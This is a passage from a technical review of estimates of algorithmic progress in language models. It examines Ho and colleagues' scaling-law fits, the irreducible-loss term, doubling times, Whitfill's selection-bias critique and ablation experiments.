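Another possible explanation is that the equation omits the irreducible loss, E. If part of the loss can't be removed, the total falls proportionally more slowly than the removable part, so an equation without E needs a smaller exponent to fit the total. According to a literature survey in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), nearly all studies that fit a power law without an irreducible loss find a compute exponent of about 0.05.

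*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) supports this explanation with a simulation. Pearce and Song used Hoffmann and colleagues' law to generate training curves for 20 models, ranging from 790 parameters to 1.58 billion, as in Kaplan and colleagues' study. Like Kaplan and colleagues, they left out the embedding parameters, which represent tokens and their positions. When they fitted a power law without E to these curves, they roughly recovered Kaplan and colleagues' small exponent, even though the curves came from a law with an exponent of 0.178. The missing E was one of three causes of the small exponent, along with the small models and the exclusion of embedding parameters.

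### Ho and colleagues' check on the irreducible loss

Ho and colleagues considered this explanation too but gave it little weight. When they added an irreducible loss to the preferred model, the exponents hardly changed, at 0.085 and 0.028. The median doubling time was 5.4 months, with a 90 per cent interval of 2.4 to 10.8 months. The same check in their preprint gave 8.8 months.

The check is less reassuring than it looks because the fitted irreducible loss, E, was 0.000 on WikiText-103, which makes the equation almost the same as before. The estimate was 0.21 on Penn Treebank and −0.11 on WikiText-2, although an irreducible loss can't be negative. The L1 penalty may have helped keep these values near zero. The dataset evidently can't determine E, and the check doesn't show what the doubling time would be if E were, say, 1.8.

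### How much of the gap comes from setting E to zero?

The refitted Hoffmann law can give a rough answer. The percentage by which total loss falls when data increases by 1 per cent is:

β × (B/D^β)/L

The same formula, with α and the parameter term, gives the response to parameters. If N and D grow in equal proportion, the response to compute is the average of the responses to parameters and data. The table applies the constants of Besiroglu and colleagues to models with 20 tokens per parameter.

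| Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Predicted loss | Response to parameters | Response to data | Response to compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 2 billion | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 3.44 | 0.080 | 0.088 | 0.084 |
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 2.53 | 0.049 | 0.051 | 0.050 |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 1.2 × 10²² | 2.13 | 0.026 | 0.026 | 0.026 |
| 70 billion (Chinchilla) | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 1.97 | 0.014 | 0.014 | 0.014 |

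The exponents in this law are about 0.35, but total loss falls far more slowly with scale because most of it is irreducible. For the model with 1 billion parameters, the elasticity of total loss with respect to compute is 0.050 in magnitude, about the same as the exponent researchers find when they fit power laws without the irreducible term E.

In an equation with E = 0 and two terms of similar size, as in the preferred model, each exponent has to be about twice the response. To match the row for 1 billion parameters, the exponents would have to be about 0.10. Ho and colleagues estimate the parameter exponent at 0.083, so setting E to zero can account for nearly all of the gap in that exponent. In the data exponent, it accounts for a factor of about 3.6 of the 12-fold difference, which leaves a factor of about 3.4 unexplained.

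This calculation is approximate because Hoffmann and colleagues used different text and a different tokeniser. The remaining gap may arise partly because many early models trained only on a benchmark's own training text and so have the same D, which leaves less variation for estimating the data exponent. The L1 penalty, which pulls the exponent towards zero, may also contribute.

### What a wrong irreducible loss does to the doubling time

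A small exponent doesn't by itself make the doubling time wrong. Suppose a year of better methods lowers the loss of the 1-billion-parameter model from 2.53 to 2.48. The growth rate of effective compute is then ln[(2.53 − E)/(2.48 − E)] divided by the compute exponent.

| Irreducible loss | Compute exponent | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1.82 | 0.178 | 20 months |
| 0 | 0.050 | 21 months |
| 0 | 0.028 | 12 months |
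| 0 | 0.178 | 74 months |

Leaving out E hardly matters in the second row, because the smaller exponent matches the true response at this size. The third row uses the preferred model's response to compute, about 0.028 when N and D grow in equal proportion, which makes the same improvement look like almost twice as much progress. The last row combines an equation without E with an exponent estimated with E, which makes progress seem far too slow. Whitfill compares the two kinds of exponent directly in a first-pass estimate that progress is overstated about ninefold, so that estimate is too high.

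A single small exponent cannot replace E over a wide range of sizes. In the refitted Hoffmann law, the response to compute falls from 0.084 to 0.014 between the smallest and largest models in the earlier table. In the preferred model, it stays between 0.027 and 0.029 when N and D both grow 1,000-fold. The preferred model therefore probably underestimates the effect of scale for small models and overestimates it for very large ones. This could lengthen or shorten the doubling time, depending on which sizes are common in which years.

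*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) reports that Hoffmann and colleagues' advice on dividing compute between N and D holds up under various changes to their analysis. This doesn't mean the doubling time is equally robust, because the two depend on the exponents differently. The growth of the best N with compute depends on β/(α+β), which stays the same if both exponents are halved. But halving both would also halve the estimated doubling time, for the same yearly fall in the two loss terms.

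Researchers are also still revising the additive form. *Skaling* (2026) proposes raising the sum of the parameter and data terms to an additional exponent, k. With a time term, k would multiply both the yearly rates and the scaling exponents, so it would cancel out of the formulas for the growth of effective inputs. Adding k could still change the doubling time by changing which coefficients fit best.

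A more systematic approach would be to find every combination of E, exponents and yearly rates that fits the 231 results nearly as well as the best one. Mlodozeniec and Frei developed such a search for scaling laws without a time term. It divides the possible coefficient values into regions, calculates the lowest error a fit in each region could have, and discards regions where that error is too high. On four published datasets, they found that standard fits had errors 2 to 180 per cent above the minimum.

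### Using compute as the only input

Since the aim is to measure savings in compute, it might seem simpler to leave out N and D and use their product. Ho and colleagues tried this in specification 18:

L = γ′ + exp[a − α_year(Y − Y₀) − α_compute·ln(C/C₀)]

Here γ′ is an irreducible loss for each benchmark and C₀ is a minimum value of compute. They report an exponent of 0.004, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.002 to 0.012, and doubling times of about 1 to 5 months. The doubling times are short because the exponent is so small. If better methods shrink the exponential term by 2 per cent a year, an exponent of 0.004 gives a doubling time of 1.7 months, while 0.022 gives 9.2 months.

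Ho and colleagues reject this version because it ignores how parameters and data depend on each other. It predicts the same loss for a model with one parameter trained on 10²⁴ tokens as for a model with 10¹² parameters trained on 10¹² tokens. The real models in the dataset are less extreme, but their ratio of tokens to parameters still varies by more than five orders of magnitude. When developers divide compute badly between parameters and data, much of it does little to reduce the loss, which can make compute in general seem less useful than it is.

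They also argue that the equation has the wrong scaling behaviour. If the two terms of Hoffmann and colleagues' law have the same constant and the same exponent α, their sum is proportional to:

(N^α + D^α)/(ND)^α

The compute-only equation has the same denominator, but its numerator doesn't grow with scale, so its loss falls faster for the same α. Ho and colleagues say this is why the fitted exponent is very small. But this difference accounts for only part of the reduction. When N and D are equal, the expression above simplifies to 2/N^α, which is proportional to C^(−α/2), so a compute-only equation with half the exponent would match it exactly. By the same reasoning, the preferred model's exponents should lead to a compute exponent of around 0.02 to 0.03, but the fitted value is 0.004.

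Cross-validation no longer counts strongly against this version. The preprint's error of 0.72 means predicted perplexities were typically wrong by a factor of 2.3, which suggests the fitting program had failed. The corrected error of 0.055 is lower than the error of either equation without a time term. But the published paper repeats the preprint's exponent and doubling times unchanged, so these figures may come from the earlier, faulty fit.

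### What counts as training data?

In the preferred model, D is the size of the dataset and doesn't count repeated passes through it, which affects what the doubling time measures. Training compute is about 6ND only if D counts every pass. With 50 passes, the actual compute is 50 times what the formula gives using the dataset's size. Halving the dataset halves the compute only if the number of passes stays the same, so the estimated compute saving applies to training runs with a fixed number of passes.

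Ho and colleagues tested two alternatives that treat repeated data differently. One counts every token a model saw, including repeats. The other gives less weight to repeated tokens, because earlier experiments had found that extra passes over the data help much less after about four. About 100 models had no reported number of passes, so the team tried both leaving them out and assuming a single pass.

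| Definition of D | Preprint median | NeurIPS median | NeurIPS 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset size | 8.4 months | 6.1 months | 2.6 to 14.8 |
| Tokens seen, unknown cases left out | 3.5 months | 3.0 months | 0.9 to 22.0 |
| Tokens seen, one pass assumed | 9.1 months | 1.7 months | −7.3 to 20.2 |
| Diminishing value, unknown cases left out | 5.7 months | 3.4 months | 0.9 to 10.9 |
| Diminishing value, one pass assumed | 9.2 months | 5.8 months | 2.4 to 16.4 |

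In the published results, the median doubling time ranges from 1.7 to 6.1 months depending on the form of the equation. The intervals are wide and overlap, so the differences could be noise, but the instability is still a reason for caution. Correcting the dataset moved one median from 9.1 to 1.7 months.

Some of the short doubling times come from coefficients that are hard to believe. When Ho and colleagues counted tokens seen and left out unknown cases, the data exponent fell from 0.030 to 0.018 and the parameter exponent rose from 0.083 to 0.168. The central estimates imply that each year better methods made data about 50 times as effective and parameters about 40 per cent less effective.

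Counting all repeats equally is probably the worst of the three definitions, since some papers report 100 to 1,000 passes over the data. Giving repeats a diminishing value is more realistic than ignoring them or counting them fully. Ho and colleagues chose dataset size, which ignores repeats, for simplicity, but they say the diminishing-value definition is also feasible.

### Was there a change in the trend?

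A single exponential can hide a period of faster or slower progress. Ho and colleagues looked for one by adding a dummy variable that is 0 for models published before the start of a chosen year and 1 for later ones, so that they could estimate separate doubling times before and after that date. They repeated the test for each year from 2016 to 2020.

The median doubling time was shorter after every cutoff, but usually only slightly. The difference was large only for 2017, the year the transformer was introduced. Ho and colleagues see no strong evidence of a drastic acceleration, though their method could easily miss a smaller one.

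The 2017 result is weak evidence of a lasting change. Shifting the cutoff to 2018 moves only one year's models from one group to the other, yet the large difference disappears. The doubling time for the earlier period also depends on the few results from before 2017. With five cutoffs to compare, one may stand out by chance.

The test is for a change in the rate of progress, but a major invention may cause a single jump, after which progress continues at the old rate. Two exponentials with different rates can't represent a jump well. A fuller test would allow both a jump and a change of rate, but it would need more early results.

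### Exponents that change over time

Better methods may also change how quickly loss falls with scale. If they do, there is no single doubling time. A version with one input shows why:

ln L = k − (β₀ + ρt)·ln(D/D₀)

Here t is the number of years since the reference year and ρ is the yearly increase in the exponent. To find the effective data, set this loss equal to the one that the original exponent β₀ would give with more data. The result is:

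ln(D_eff/D₀) = (1 + ρt/β₀)·ln(D/D₀)

Effective data therefore grows at a rate of (ρ/β₀)·ln(D/D₀), which is zero at the minimum dataset size D₀ and rises with D. If β₀ is 0.05 and ρ is 0.003 a year, effective data doubles every 30 months for a dataset 100 times the minimum, every 15 months for one 10,000 times the minimum, and every 7.5 months for one 100 million times the minimum.

The doubling time also depends on the reference year, because a fixed increase of 0.003 matters less once the exponent has grown. The exponents in specification 15 change over time, so Ho and colleagues' numerical procedure can calculate its doubling time only for a particular compute budget and date. Pooling that estimate with those from the other specifications treats it as though it applied at every budget and date.

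A single change in the exponent can also look like steady progress. Suppose a new design raises the compute exponent by 20 per cent, so that its advantage is proportional to C^0.2. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used for notable models grew 4.1-fold a year. At that pace, the advantage would grow by a third each year and double about every 30 months, even if nobody invented anything after the new design was adopted. If the equation had fixed exponents and a time term, this growth would be counted in the time term.

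*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* raises the possibility that developers found methods suited to large scale because they were increasing compute. If compute stopped growing, they might instead look for methods that make better use of small training runs. In that case, a trend from a decade of growing compute would be a poor guide to progress with a fixed amount of compute.

### The compute-equivalent gain from the transformer

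Ho and colleagues also used their equation to estimate how much compute the transformer saves. They multiplied the predicted loss of every transformer by a factor between 0 and 1, leaving the predictions for other designs unchanged. They estimated that the transformer reduces loss by 5.4 per cent, with a 90 per cent interval of 3.8 to 6.9 per cent.

They then calculated how far they could reduce a transformer's N and D before its advantage disappeared. The median compute-equivalent gain over 100 bootstrap resamples was 9.6-fold, with a 90 per cent interval of 4.3 to 34.5. They describe this as about 23 per cent of all algorithmic gains over nine years on a logarithmic scale, or nearly two years of progress. The preprint's estimate was 7.2-fold, with a 95 per cent interval of 3.3 to 45.7, and the published paper's discussion still gives that interval, rounded to 3 to 46.

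The conversion from 5.4 per cent to 9.6-fold depends on the weak response to scale and on E, the irreducible loss. Without E, the gain hardly varies with size. Ho and colleagues got 8.4-fold at 10²² FLOP and 9.6-fold at 10²⁵. With the refitted Hoffmann constants, which include E, the same 5.4 per cent cut in total loss is equivalent to a gain of 2-fold at 1.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, 3.3-fold at 1.2 × 10²⁰, 13-fold at 1.2 × 10²² and about 600-fold at Chinchilla's scale. The gain grows because removing a fixed percentage of the total loss takes far more compute as the loss approaches its floor.

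The 600-fold figure is unrealistic because no design could keep removing 5.4 per cent of a loss that is mostly irreducible. But the comparison shows that the nearly constant gain results from the equation's form. Gundlach and colleagues' extrapolations suggest that scale plays a larger role. They attribute most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to the switch from LSTMs to transformers and the move to Chinchilla's division of compute, both of which save more at larger budgets.

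When the transformer is accounted for separately, the central coefficients imply a doubling time of about 3.4 months, compared with 6.6 for the preferred model, even though this version should leave less progress for the time term to explain. The data term's yearly rate of decline rose from 0.038 to 0.052, but the drop in the data exponent from 0.030 to 0.018 shortened the doubling time more. Ho and colleagues don't report a bootstrap median for this version, and the coefficients are too uncertain to show that progress was faster. But the fit does show that adding a term can change the exponents enough to outweigh the effect the term was meant to measure.

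### Dividing the improvement between scale and algorithms

Ho and colleagues also asked how much of the improvement in perplexity came from larger models and datasets and how much from better methods. The coefficients alone aren't enough to work this out, because the effect of one change depends on which others have already happened. The team therefore used Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors.

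Suppose an old model has a perplexity of 100. Increasing its scale alone would lower this to 50, better methods alone would lower it to 80, and both together would lower it to 40. If scale comes first, it accounts for 50 points and better methods for 10. If better methods come first, they account for 20 points and scale for 40. The Shapley value is each factor's average contribution over all possible orders. Here, that is 45 points for scale, or 75 per cent of the total reduction, and 15 points for better methods, or 25 per cent.

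Ho and colleagues applied this to pairs of models, using the preferred model's predictions. The table shows some of the published results. It leaves out parameter efficiency, which was almost always zero.

| Models compared | Larger models | More data | Better use of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network (2012) to LSTM (2016) | 16.9% | 40.4% | 43.8% |
| Recurrent network (2012) to Gopher (2021) | 54.8% | 24.0% | 21.7% |
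| LSTM (2016) to Gopher (2021) | 68.8% | 17.6% | 13.9% |
| Transformer (2018) to GPT-2 (2019) | 56.8% | 38.2% | 5.0% |
| Transformer (2018) to Gopher (2021) | 61.9% | 25.4% | 12.9% |

Ho and colleagues summarise the results as 60 to 95 per cent from scaling and 5 to 40 per cent from algorithms. The first row falls slightly outside these ranges, which haven't changed since the preprint. The researchers think the share due to algorithms is smaller in later comparisons mainly because spending on compute rose sharply, since their tests for a change in the trend don't show that algorithmic progress slowed after the transformer.

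Algorithms look more important when progress is measured in effective compute than in perplexity. Physical compute grew about a millionfold between 2014 and 2023, while better methods gave an estimated 22,000-fold gain. On a logarithmic scale, better methods account for 42 per cent of the total growth, but only about half that share of the fall in perplexity from the 2012 recurrent network to Gopher. One reason is that the preferred model attributes nearly all algorithmic progress to data, and doubling the data shrinks its loss term by only 2.1 per cent, compared with 5.6 per cent for parameters.

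Calculating the Shapley values doesn't require dividing by a small exponent, so they are less sensitive to its value than the doubling time is. They still depend on how the equation divides the yearly fall in loss between scale and time. If the fitted exponents are too small, scaling's true share of that fall is larger than these percentages.

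## Does the time coefficient measure better algorithms or developers' choices?

The time coefficient isolates better algorithms only if the scale developers choose is unrelated to how good their methods are for that year. Whitfill argues that the two are probably related. If so, Ho and colleagues' equation gives a biased estimate of how much scale lowers the loss, and therefore of how fast methods improved. Collecting more models of the same kind wouldn't remove the bias, which could make progress look either too fast or too slow. Whitfill's rough suggestion that it looks nine times too fast is not convincing, but a much smaller bias could still change the doubling time a lot.

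### Separating date from scale

Newer models tend to have better methods, more parameters and more training data, all at once. Suppose every model followed the same trend, with ln D rising by exactly g a year. The equation with a single input would then become:

ln L = constant − (βg + β_year)(Y − Y₀)

The results would determine the sum βg + β_year, but any division of it between scale and time would fit equally well.

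Real models don't follow the trend exactly, so some have similar dates but different scales, and comparing them determines the exponent β. The time term then accounts for the part of the yearly fall in loss that growth in scale doesn't explain. A stronger trend leaves less variation in scale among models of similar date, which makes the estimate of β less precise. If the correlation between ln D and the date were 0.9, only 19 per cent of the variance in ln D would be unexplained by date, and the standard error of β would be 2.3 times as large as with no correlation.

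Erdil and Besiroglu's image study had the same difficulty. In *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, an online discussion of the study, one of its authors wrote that the analysis needed more models with unusual amounts of compute or data for their year. More than half of the models used the same training set, so the estimates for data were highly uncertain. Such unusual models are rare partly because techniques designed for large models often do worse than older methods at small scale, so developers have little reason to perfect them there. The author thought this made compute and data look more important than they are.

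A strong trend by itself makes the estimate noisy without biasing it. The bootstrap intervals reflect that noise, but not the bias that Whitfill describes.

### Differences between developers

Whitfill adds a term to each effective input for how far a model's methods differ from the average for its date:

N_eff = N·exp(α′(Y − Y₀) + ε_N)

D_eff = D·exp(β′(Y − Y₀) + ε_D)

A model with ε_D = 0.69 uses data twice as effectively as the average model of that date. Both ε terms average zero and are uncorrelated with the date, because α′ and β′ already contain any trend. The scaling law becomes:

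L = E + (A/(N·e^(ε_N))^α)·exp(−α_year(Y − Y₀)) + (B/(D·e^(ε_D))^β)·exp(−β_year(Y − Y₀))

Ho and colleagues couldn't include the ε terms because nobody observes them directly. If these terms were unrelated to N and D, leaving them out would only add noise. But Whitfill expects them to be related, because developers can test their methods in small experiments before deciding how large a model to train.

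The differences in efficiency seem to be large. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) analysed 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, relating each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, to its training compute, release period and developer. Some developers needed up to 61 times less compute than a comparison group of small developers to reach the same score. Among models from the same developer, those at the 90th percentile of efficiency were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th, after adjusting for release period. These figures probably exaggerate the differences in basic training methods, because they also reflect fine-tuning, specialisation and errors in the compute estimates.

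### How the bias arises

To work out the bias, Whitfill uses the equation with a single input, which now has an extra term:

ln L = ln B − β ln D − β_year(Y − Y₀) − βε_D

A fit without ε_D has to attribute its effect to the other variables. Economists call the resulting error omitted-variable bias. Its size depends on how strongly ε_D varies with ln D among models of the same date:

k = Cov(ln D, ε_D)/V

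The covariance, Cov, is positive if models with more data tend to have better methods and negative if they tend to have worse ones. V is the variance of ln D that remains after removing its trend over time. On average, ε_D rises by k for each unit by which ln D exceeds the trend. Substituting this relation into the equation gives:

ln L = constant − β(1 + k)·ln D − (β_year − βgk)(Y − Y₀) + noise

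The fit therefore estimates the exponent as β(1 + k) instead of β, and the yearly rate as β_year − βgk instead of β_year. If r = β_year/β is the true growth rate of effective data, the estimated rate and its bias are:

r̂ = (r − gk)/(1 + k)

r̂ − r = −(r + g)·k/(1 + k)

Suppose better methods raise effective data at a rate of 0.5 a year, while datasets grow at a rate of 1.0 a year. If models with ten times the data have methods that are 1.6 times as effective, k is 0.2 and the estimated rate is 0.25. The fit attributes some of the benefit of better methods to the extra data, so the time term accounts for less of the yearly fall in loss. If the models with more data instead have methods that are 1.6 times less effective, k is −0.2 and the estimated rate is 0.875. The true doubling time is 17 months in both cases, but the estimates are 33 and 9.5 months.

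Whitfill's theorem says that the bias has the opposite sign to Cov(ln D, ε_D) under four conditions:

- datasets grow over time
- more data lowers the loss (β > 0)
- methods improve over time (β_year > 0)
- the covariance is greater than −V, so k is greater than −1

The last condition, which Whitfill describes as technical, probably holds. If k were below −1, developers with more data would have such poor methods that their models had higher losses than others of the same date, and the fitted exponent would be negative. Ho and colleagues' fitted exponents are positive.

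The theorem gives the bias that would remain in an unlimited dataset, so more results of the same kind would only narrow the interval around the wrong value. The theorem covers one input at a time, and in the full equation the errors from parameters and data could add up or partly cancel.

### Which way does the bias go?

The covariance could plausibly be positive or negative. Developers with the largest datasets may also have the best algorithms, because the engineering skill needed to assemble a huge dataset tends to come with other technical skills. In that case the covariance would be positive, and the published estimate would understate progress.

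But better algorithms can also reduce the need for scale. Whitfill imagines Anthropic and xAI competing to release the best model. If Anthropic only wants to win, and its algorithms are good enough to do so with a modest dataset, it has no reason to use more data. Developers with better algorithms would then tend to use less data, and the published estimate would overstate progress.

Mertens and colleagues found mixed results. Developers that trained larger models than others at the time looked less efficient, which suggests a negative covariance, but the estimate was imprecise and not statistically significant. But all the major developers looked more efficient than the comparison group of developers with small average training runs, which suggests a positive covariance. Most of these models are newer than those in Ho and colleagues' dataset.

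Researchers often trained older models on a benchmark's own training text, so the choice of benchmark determined D regardless of how good their methods were. This weakens the idea that developers adjusted their data to suit their algorithms. It doesn't rule out selection, because the researchers who first moved to large web datasets may also have adopted better methods early, which would make the covariance positive.

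### The simulation

Whitfill used a simulation to see how large the bias could be. It kept the real dates and dataset sizes from Ho and colleagues' study but calculated artificial losses from the one-input equation, with an exponent of 0.37 and effective data growing by 45 per cent a year, about half the rate in Ho and colleagues' preprint. Whitfill drew ε_D from a normal distribution with a standard deviation equal to half the average cumulative progress across the models. Whitfill ran 1,000 simulations at each level of correlation between ε_D and dataset size, keeping ε_D uncorrelated with the date, and refitted the equation without ε_D each time.

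| Correlation between dataset size and quality of methods | Estimated growth per year | Doubling time for effective data |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 93% | 8.9 months |
| 0 (no bias) | 45% | 18.5 months |
| 0.5 | 16.5% | 50 months |

The percentages are continuous growth rates, so 45 per cent means r = 0.45.

The formula for r̂ reproduces both biased results if datasets grew at a rate of about 0.95 a year and k was about 0.25 in one case and −0.25 in the other. Models trained on ten times as much data would then tend to use methods about 1.8 times better or worse. This assumption isn't extreme compared with the differences that Mertens and colleagues found.

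Whitfill warns against taking the exact numbers seriously, because they depend heavily on the assumed spread of ε_D. Whitfill also chose the simulated correlation, so the simulation can't show what the actual correlation was.

### Is progress overstated ninefold?

Whitfill looks for evidence of actual bias by comparing two estimates of the data exponent, β. Besiroglu and colleagues got about 0.37 from Hoffmann and colleagues' training runs, which all used the same algorithms, so this selection bias can't affect the estimate. Ho and colleagues' preprint gives 0.04. Since the rate of progress is β_year/β, a value of β nine times too small would make the estimated rate about nine times too high.

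Whitfill calls this very much a first-pass argument and says the two studies could differ for many other reasons. Whitfill also notes that Ho and colleagues attribute the gap to the scale of their models. Using the published exponent of 0.030 would raise the factor from nine to twelve.

The two exponents aren't directly comparable because only Besiroglu and colleagues' fit includes an irreducible loss. Whitfill's derivation assumes this loss is near zero, so 0.37 is the wrong exponent to use in it. Accounting for this difference reduces the gap with the published exponent from a factor of 12 to about 3.4.

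The ninefold figure also comes from correcting the exponent but not the yearly rate. According to Whitfill's formulas, selection that makes the exponent too small also makes β_year too large. If selection alone had reduced the exponent from 0.37 to 0.04, k would be −0.89. Correcting both coefficients, with the preprint's β_year of 0.036 and data growth of 0.95 a year, then gives a true growth rate of about −0.75, which would mean that methods lost more than half their effectiveness each year. Selection therefore can't explain the whole gap between the two exponents, because with an exponent of 0.37, the growth in datasets alone should have reduced the data term by far more than the total reduction in the fitted equation.

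The same reasoning gives a rough upper limit for the exponent. In the NeurIPS estimates, growth in data and better methods together shrink the data term by about 6.7 per cent a year. If methods didn't get worse, the exponent can't be more than about 0.067/0.95 = 0.07, assuming the parameter term is right. But even this range leaves a lot of room for error:

| Data exponent | Growth rate of effective data | Doubling time |
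|---|---|---|
| 0.03 (published estimate) | 1.27 | 6.6 months |
| 0.04 | 0.71 | 12 months |
| 0.05 | 0.38 | 22 months |
| 0.07 | 0 | no progress |

### Replies and later work

Ho, the lead author of the original study, calls the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" in Epoch AI's newsletter essay and repeats the ninefold figure as a possibility. Ho still thinks efficiency improves several times a year, because different methods and individual comparisons of models give similar rates. But most of these estimates also come from models whose developers chose their own scale, so the agreement is only partly reassuring. According to the essay, Whitfill also found a bug in the study's code, but it didn't change the numbers much.

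A later study avoids part of the problem by comparing models within a family. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, used the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose members differ in size but share nearly the same training methods. Instead of loss, they used the time horizon, which is the length of software task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. They estimated how strongly the time horizon responds to compute within each family, then calculated progress as:

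growth rate from better methods = (growth rate of time horizon)/(response to compute) − growth rate of compute

This has the same form as s/β − g, but differences between developers can't distort the response to compute. The estimated growth rate was 1.27 a year, or about 3.5-fold, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.9-fold to 37-fold. The central estimate is close to Ho and colleagues' and gives no sign of a ninefold error.

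It is only an indirect check, though, because it covers more recent models, uses a different performance measure and includes some gains from training after the main phase. Whitfill and colleagues also urge caution about generalising from two model families. The Llama models were all trained on the same amount of text, so the larger models had less data per parameter. The researchers adjusted for this with Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law, but the benefits of compute still seemed to level off slightly for the largest models.

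Whitfill doesn't seem to treat the ninefold figure as a standard correction. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Whitfill co-wrote, lists Ho and colleagues' estimate as threefold a year and the later one as 3.5-fold, without adjusting either. It recommends that AI companies publish the training compute of models released after 2024, since outside estimates are uncertain. Those figures would reduce errors in measuring scale but wouldn't remove selection bias.

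### Experiments and instrumental variables

One of the two remedies Whitfill proposes is to run experiments in which researchers assign compute or algorithms at random, so that scale can't depend on the quality of the methods. Experiments can also test whether a method's advantage grows with scale. Gundlach and colleagues argue from their own experiments that growth in compute, rather than the passage of time, may explain most of the measured progress.

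The other remedy is an instrumental variable, which is something that changes how much compute or data developers use without changing how good their algorithms are. An unexpected delay in delivering chips might work if it forced some developers to shorten training runs they had already designed. If Z records which models the delay affected, the exponent is:

β = −Cov(Z, ln L)/Cov(Z, ln D)

Researchers would first remove the trend over time from all three variables. Suppose the affected models trained on half as much data as others of the same date, and the natural log of their loss was 0.035 higher. The exponent would be 0.035 divided by the natural log of 2 (0.69), or about 0.05. The calculation doesn't need to account for the quality of the methods because the delay affected good and bad methods alike.

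A usable instrument would have to change scale substantially among models of the same date, because dividing by a small change gives a very uncertain exponent. It would also have to affect the loss only through scale. A long shortage of chips would probably fail this second test, since developers might respond by working harder on efficiency and would also have less compute for research. A commenter in *Revisiting algorithmic progress* argues that better algorithms come from spending a lot of compute on experiments. If so, a shortage would lead to worse methods as well as smaller training runs. Another participant replies that most of those experiments are small.

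The instrument also mustn't affect which results researchers publish. If developers abandoned the shortened runs that turned out badly, estimates from the remaining models would understate the harm of training on less data. The full equation has two inputs, parameters and data, so it would need at least two instruments that change them in different proportions. A chip delay that always reduced both by the same percentage could be used to estimate the effect of compute as a whole, but not the separate exponents.

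## Do direct comparisons of old and new algorithms support a constant trend?

Experiments that train models with old and new methods side by side show large gains, but not a constant trend. Gundlach and colleagues found that the innovations they tested gave small models less than a tenfold gain, and that the transformer's advantage grew with compute. If this pattern continues at larger scales, much of the progress that the augmented scaling law attributes to the date comes from larger training runs, which benefit more from a few inventions.

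### Where the 22,000-fold figure comes from

The best-known total for algorithmic progress, an efficiency gain of about 22,000 times from 2014 to 2023, is an extrapolation. It applies Ho and colleagues' aggregate doubling time of 7.5 months to the full 108 months, which gives 14.4 doublings. The count starts in 2014 because the earliest model in the dataset with known training compute dates from that year.

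| Doubling time | Gain over nine years (2014–2023) | Gain over eleven years (2012–2023) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 months (fast end of the 90% interval) | about 10¹⁹ | about 2 × 10²³ |
| 6.1 months (preferred model) | 210,000 | 3.3 million |
| 7.5 months (aggregate median) | 22,000 | 200,000 |
| 8 months (rounded headline) | 12,000 | 93,000 |
| 22.5 months (slow end of the 90% interval) | 28 | 58 |

Later papers often cite the 22,000-fold gain for the longer period. Gundlach and colleagues cite it for 2012 to 2023 with a rate of 2.83-fold a year, but that rate would produce a gain of about 93,000-fold over eleven years.

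Ho and colleagues call the extrapolation naive. They wouldn't expect a gain this large in their data, since early researchers probably never trained language models with very large amounts of compute. But they say its absence still raises questions about extending the trend over many years. Besiroglu, who co-led the study, nevertheless told MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, that the preferred explanation of the results was a "roughly constant rate" of algorithmic progress.

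### Later models that matched an earlier loss

Ho and colleagues also ran a check that doesn't use a scaling law. They chose two transformers, Megatron-LM and ALiBi, found later models with about the same loss, and drew a line through the compute each one used. The compute needed to match Megatron-LM's loss halved every 11.7 months, while for ALiBi's loss it halved every 16.6 months. Over nine years, these rates would reduce the compute needed by factors of about 600 and 90.

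As the researchers point out, both results lie inside the aggregate interval of 1.7 to 22.5 months. But both are above the preferred model's 90 per cent interval, which ends at 11.3 months. One possible reason is that the comparisons cover only 2019 to 2023, so they leave out the earlier switch to transformers, which may have been the largest single gain.

The two rates are too uncertain to show a slowdown, though. The charts label only seven and six models, respectively. The Megatron-LM comparison also treats any loss from 2.87 to 3.06 as a match, and that gap of 0.19 equals almost two years of progress if better methods cut perplexity by 10 per cent a year. Ho and colleagues don't rely on this check, partly because the result depends on the reference model.

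### Replacing one component at a time

Experiments can isolate individual inventions. Gundlach and colleagues started with a modern transformer of 3.6 million parameters and replaced one component at a time with an older version, a procedure called ablation. They retuned the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters, and measured the compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the target they chose because it was the lowest loss every version could reach. This loss corresponds to a perplexity of about 200, so the experiment compares very weak models.

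| Component | Newer version | Older version | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalisation, which keeps values inside the network in a stable range | before each layer | after each layer | 1.87 |
| Optimiser, the rule for adjusting parameters | AdamW | SGD | 1.67 |
| Position encoding, which represents the order of tokens | rotary | sinusoidal | 1.44 |
| Activation function, a step inside each layer | SwiGLU | GeLU | 1.17 |
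| Learning-rate schedule | cosine decay | linear or inverse square-root decay | under 1.05 |

When Gundlach and colleagues compared the complete modern transformer with an LSTM, they found a 7.9-fold gain. Multiplying the separate gains, including the one from replacing an LSTM with an early transformer, predicts a 21.7-fold gain. Reverting four components of the transformer together showed a similar shortfall, with a loss of 1.33-fold instead of the predicted 3.55-fold.

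They explain this by saying that the parts of a modern network suit one another. A Model T engine might perform worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, so swapping only the engine would exaggerate how much engines have improved. The size of the shortfall depends partly on how they measured the joint gain. The figures of 7.9 and 1.33 come from curves fitted to many training runs, while individual runs give 5.9 and 2.7. Both methods put the joint gains well below the products.

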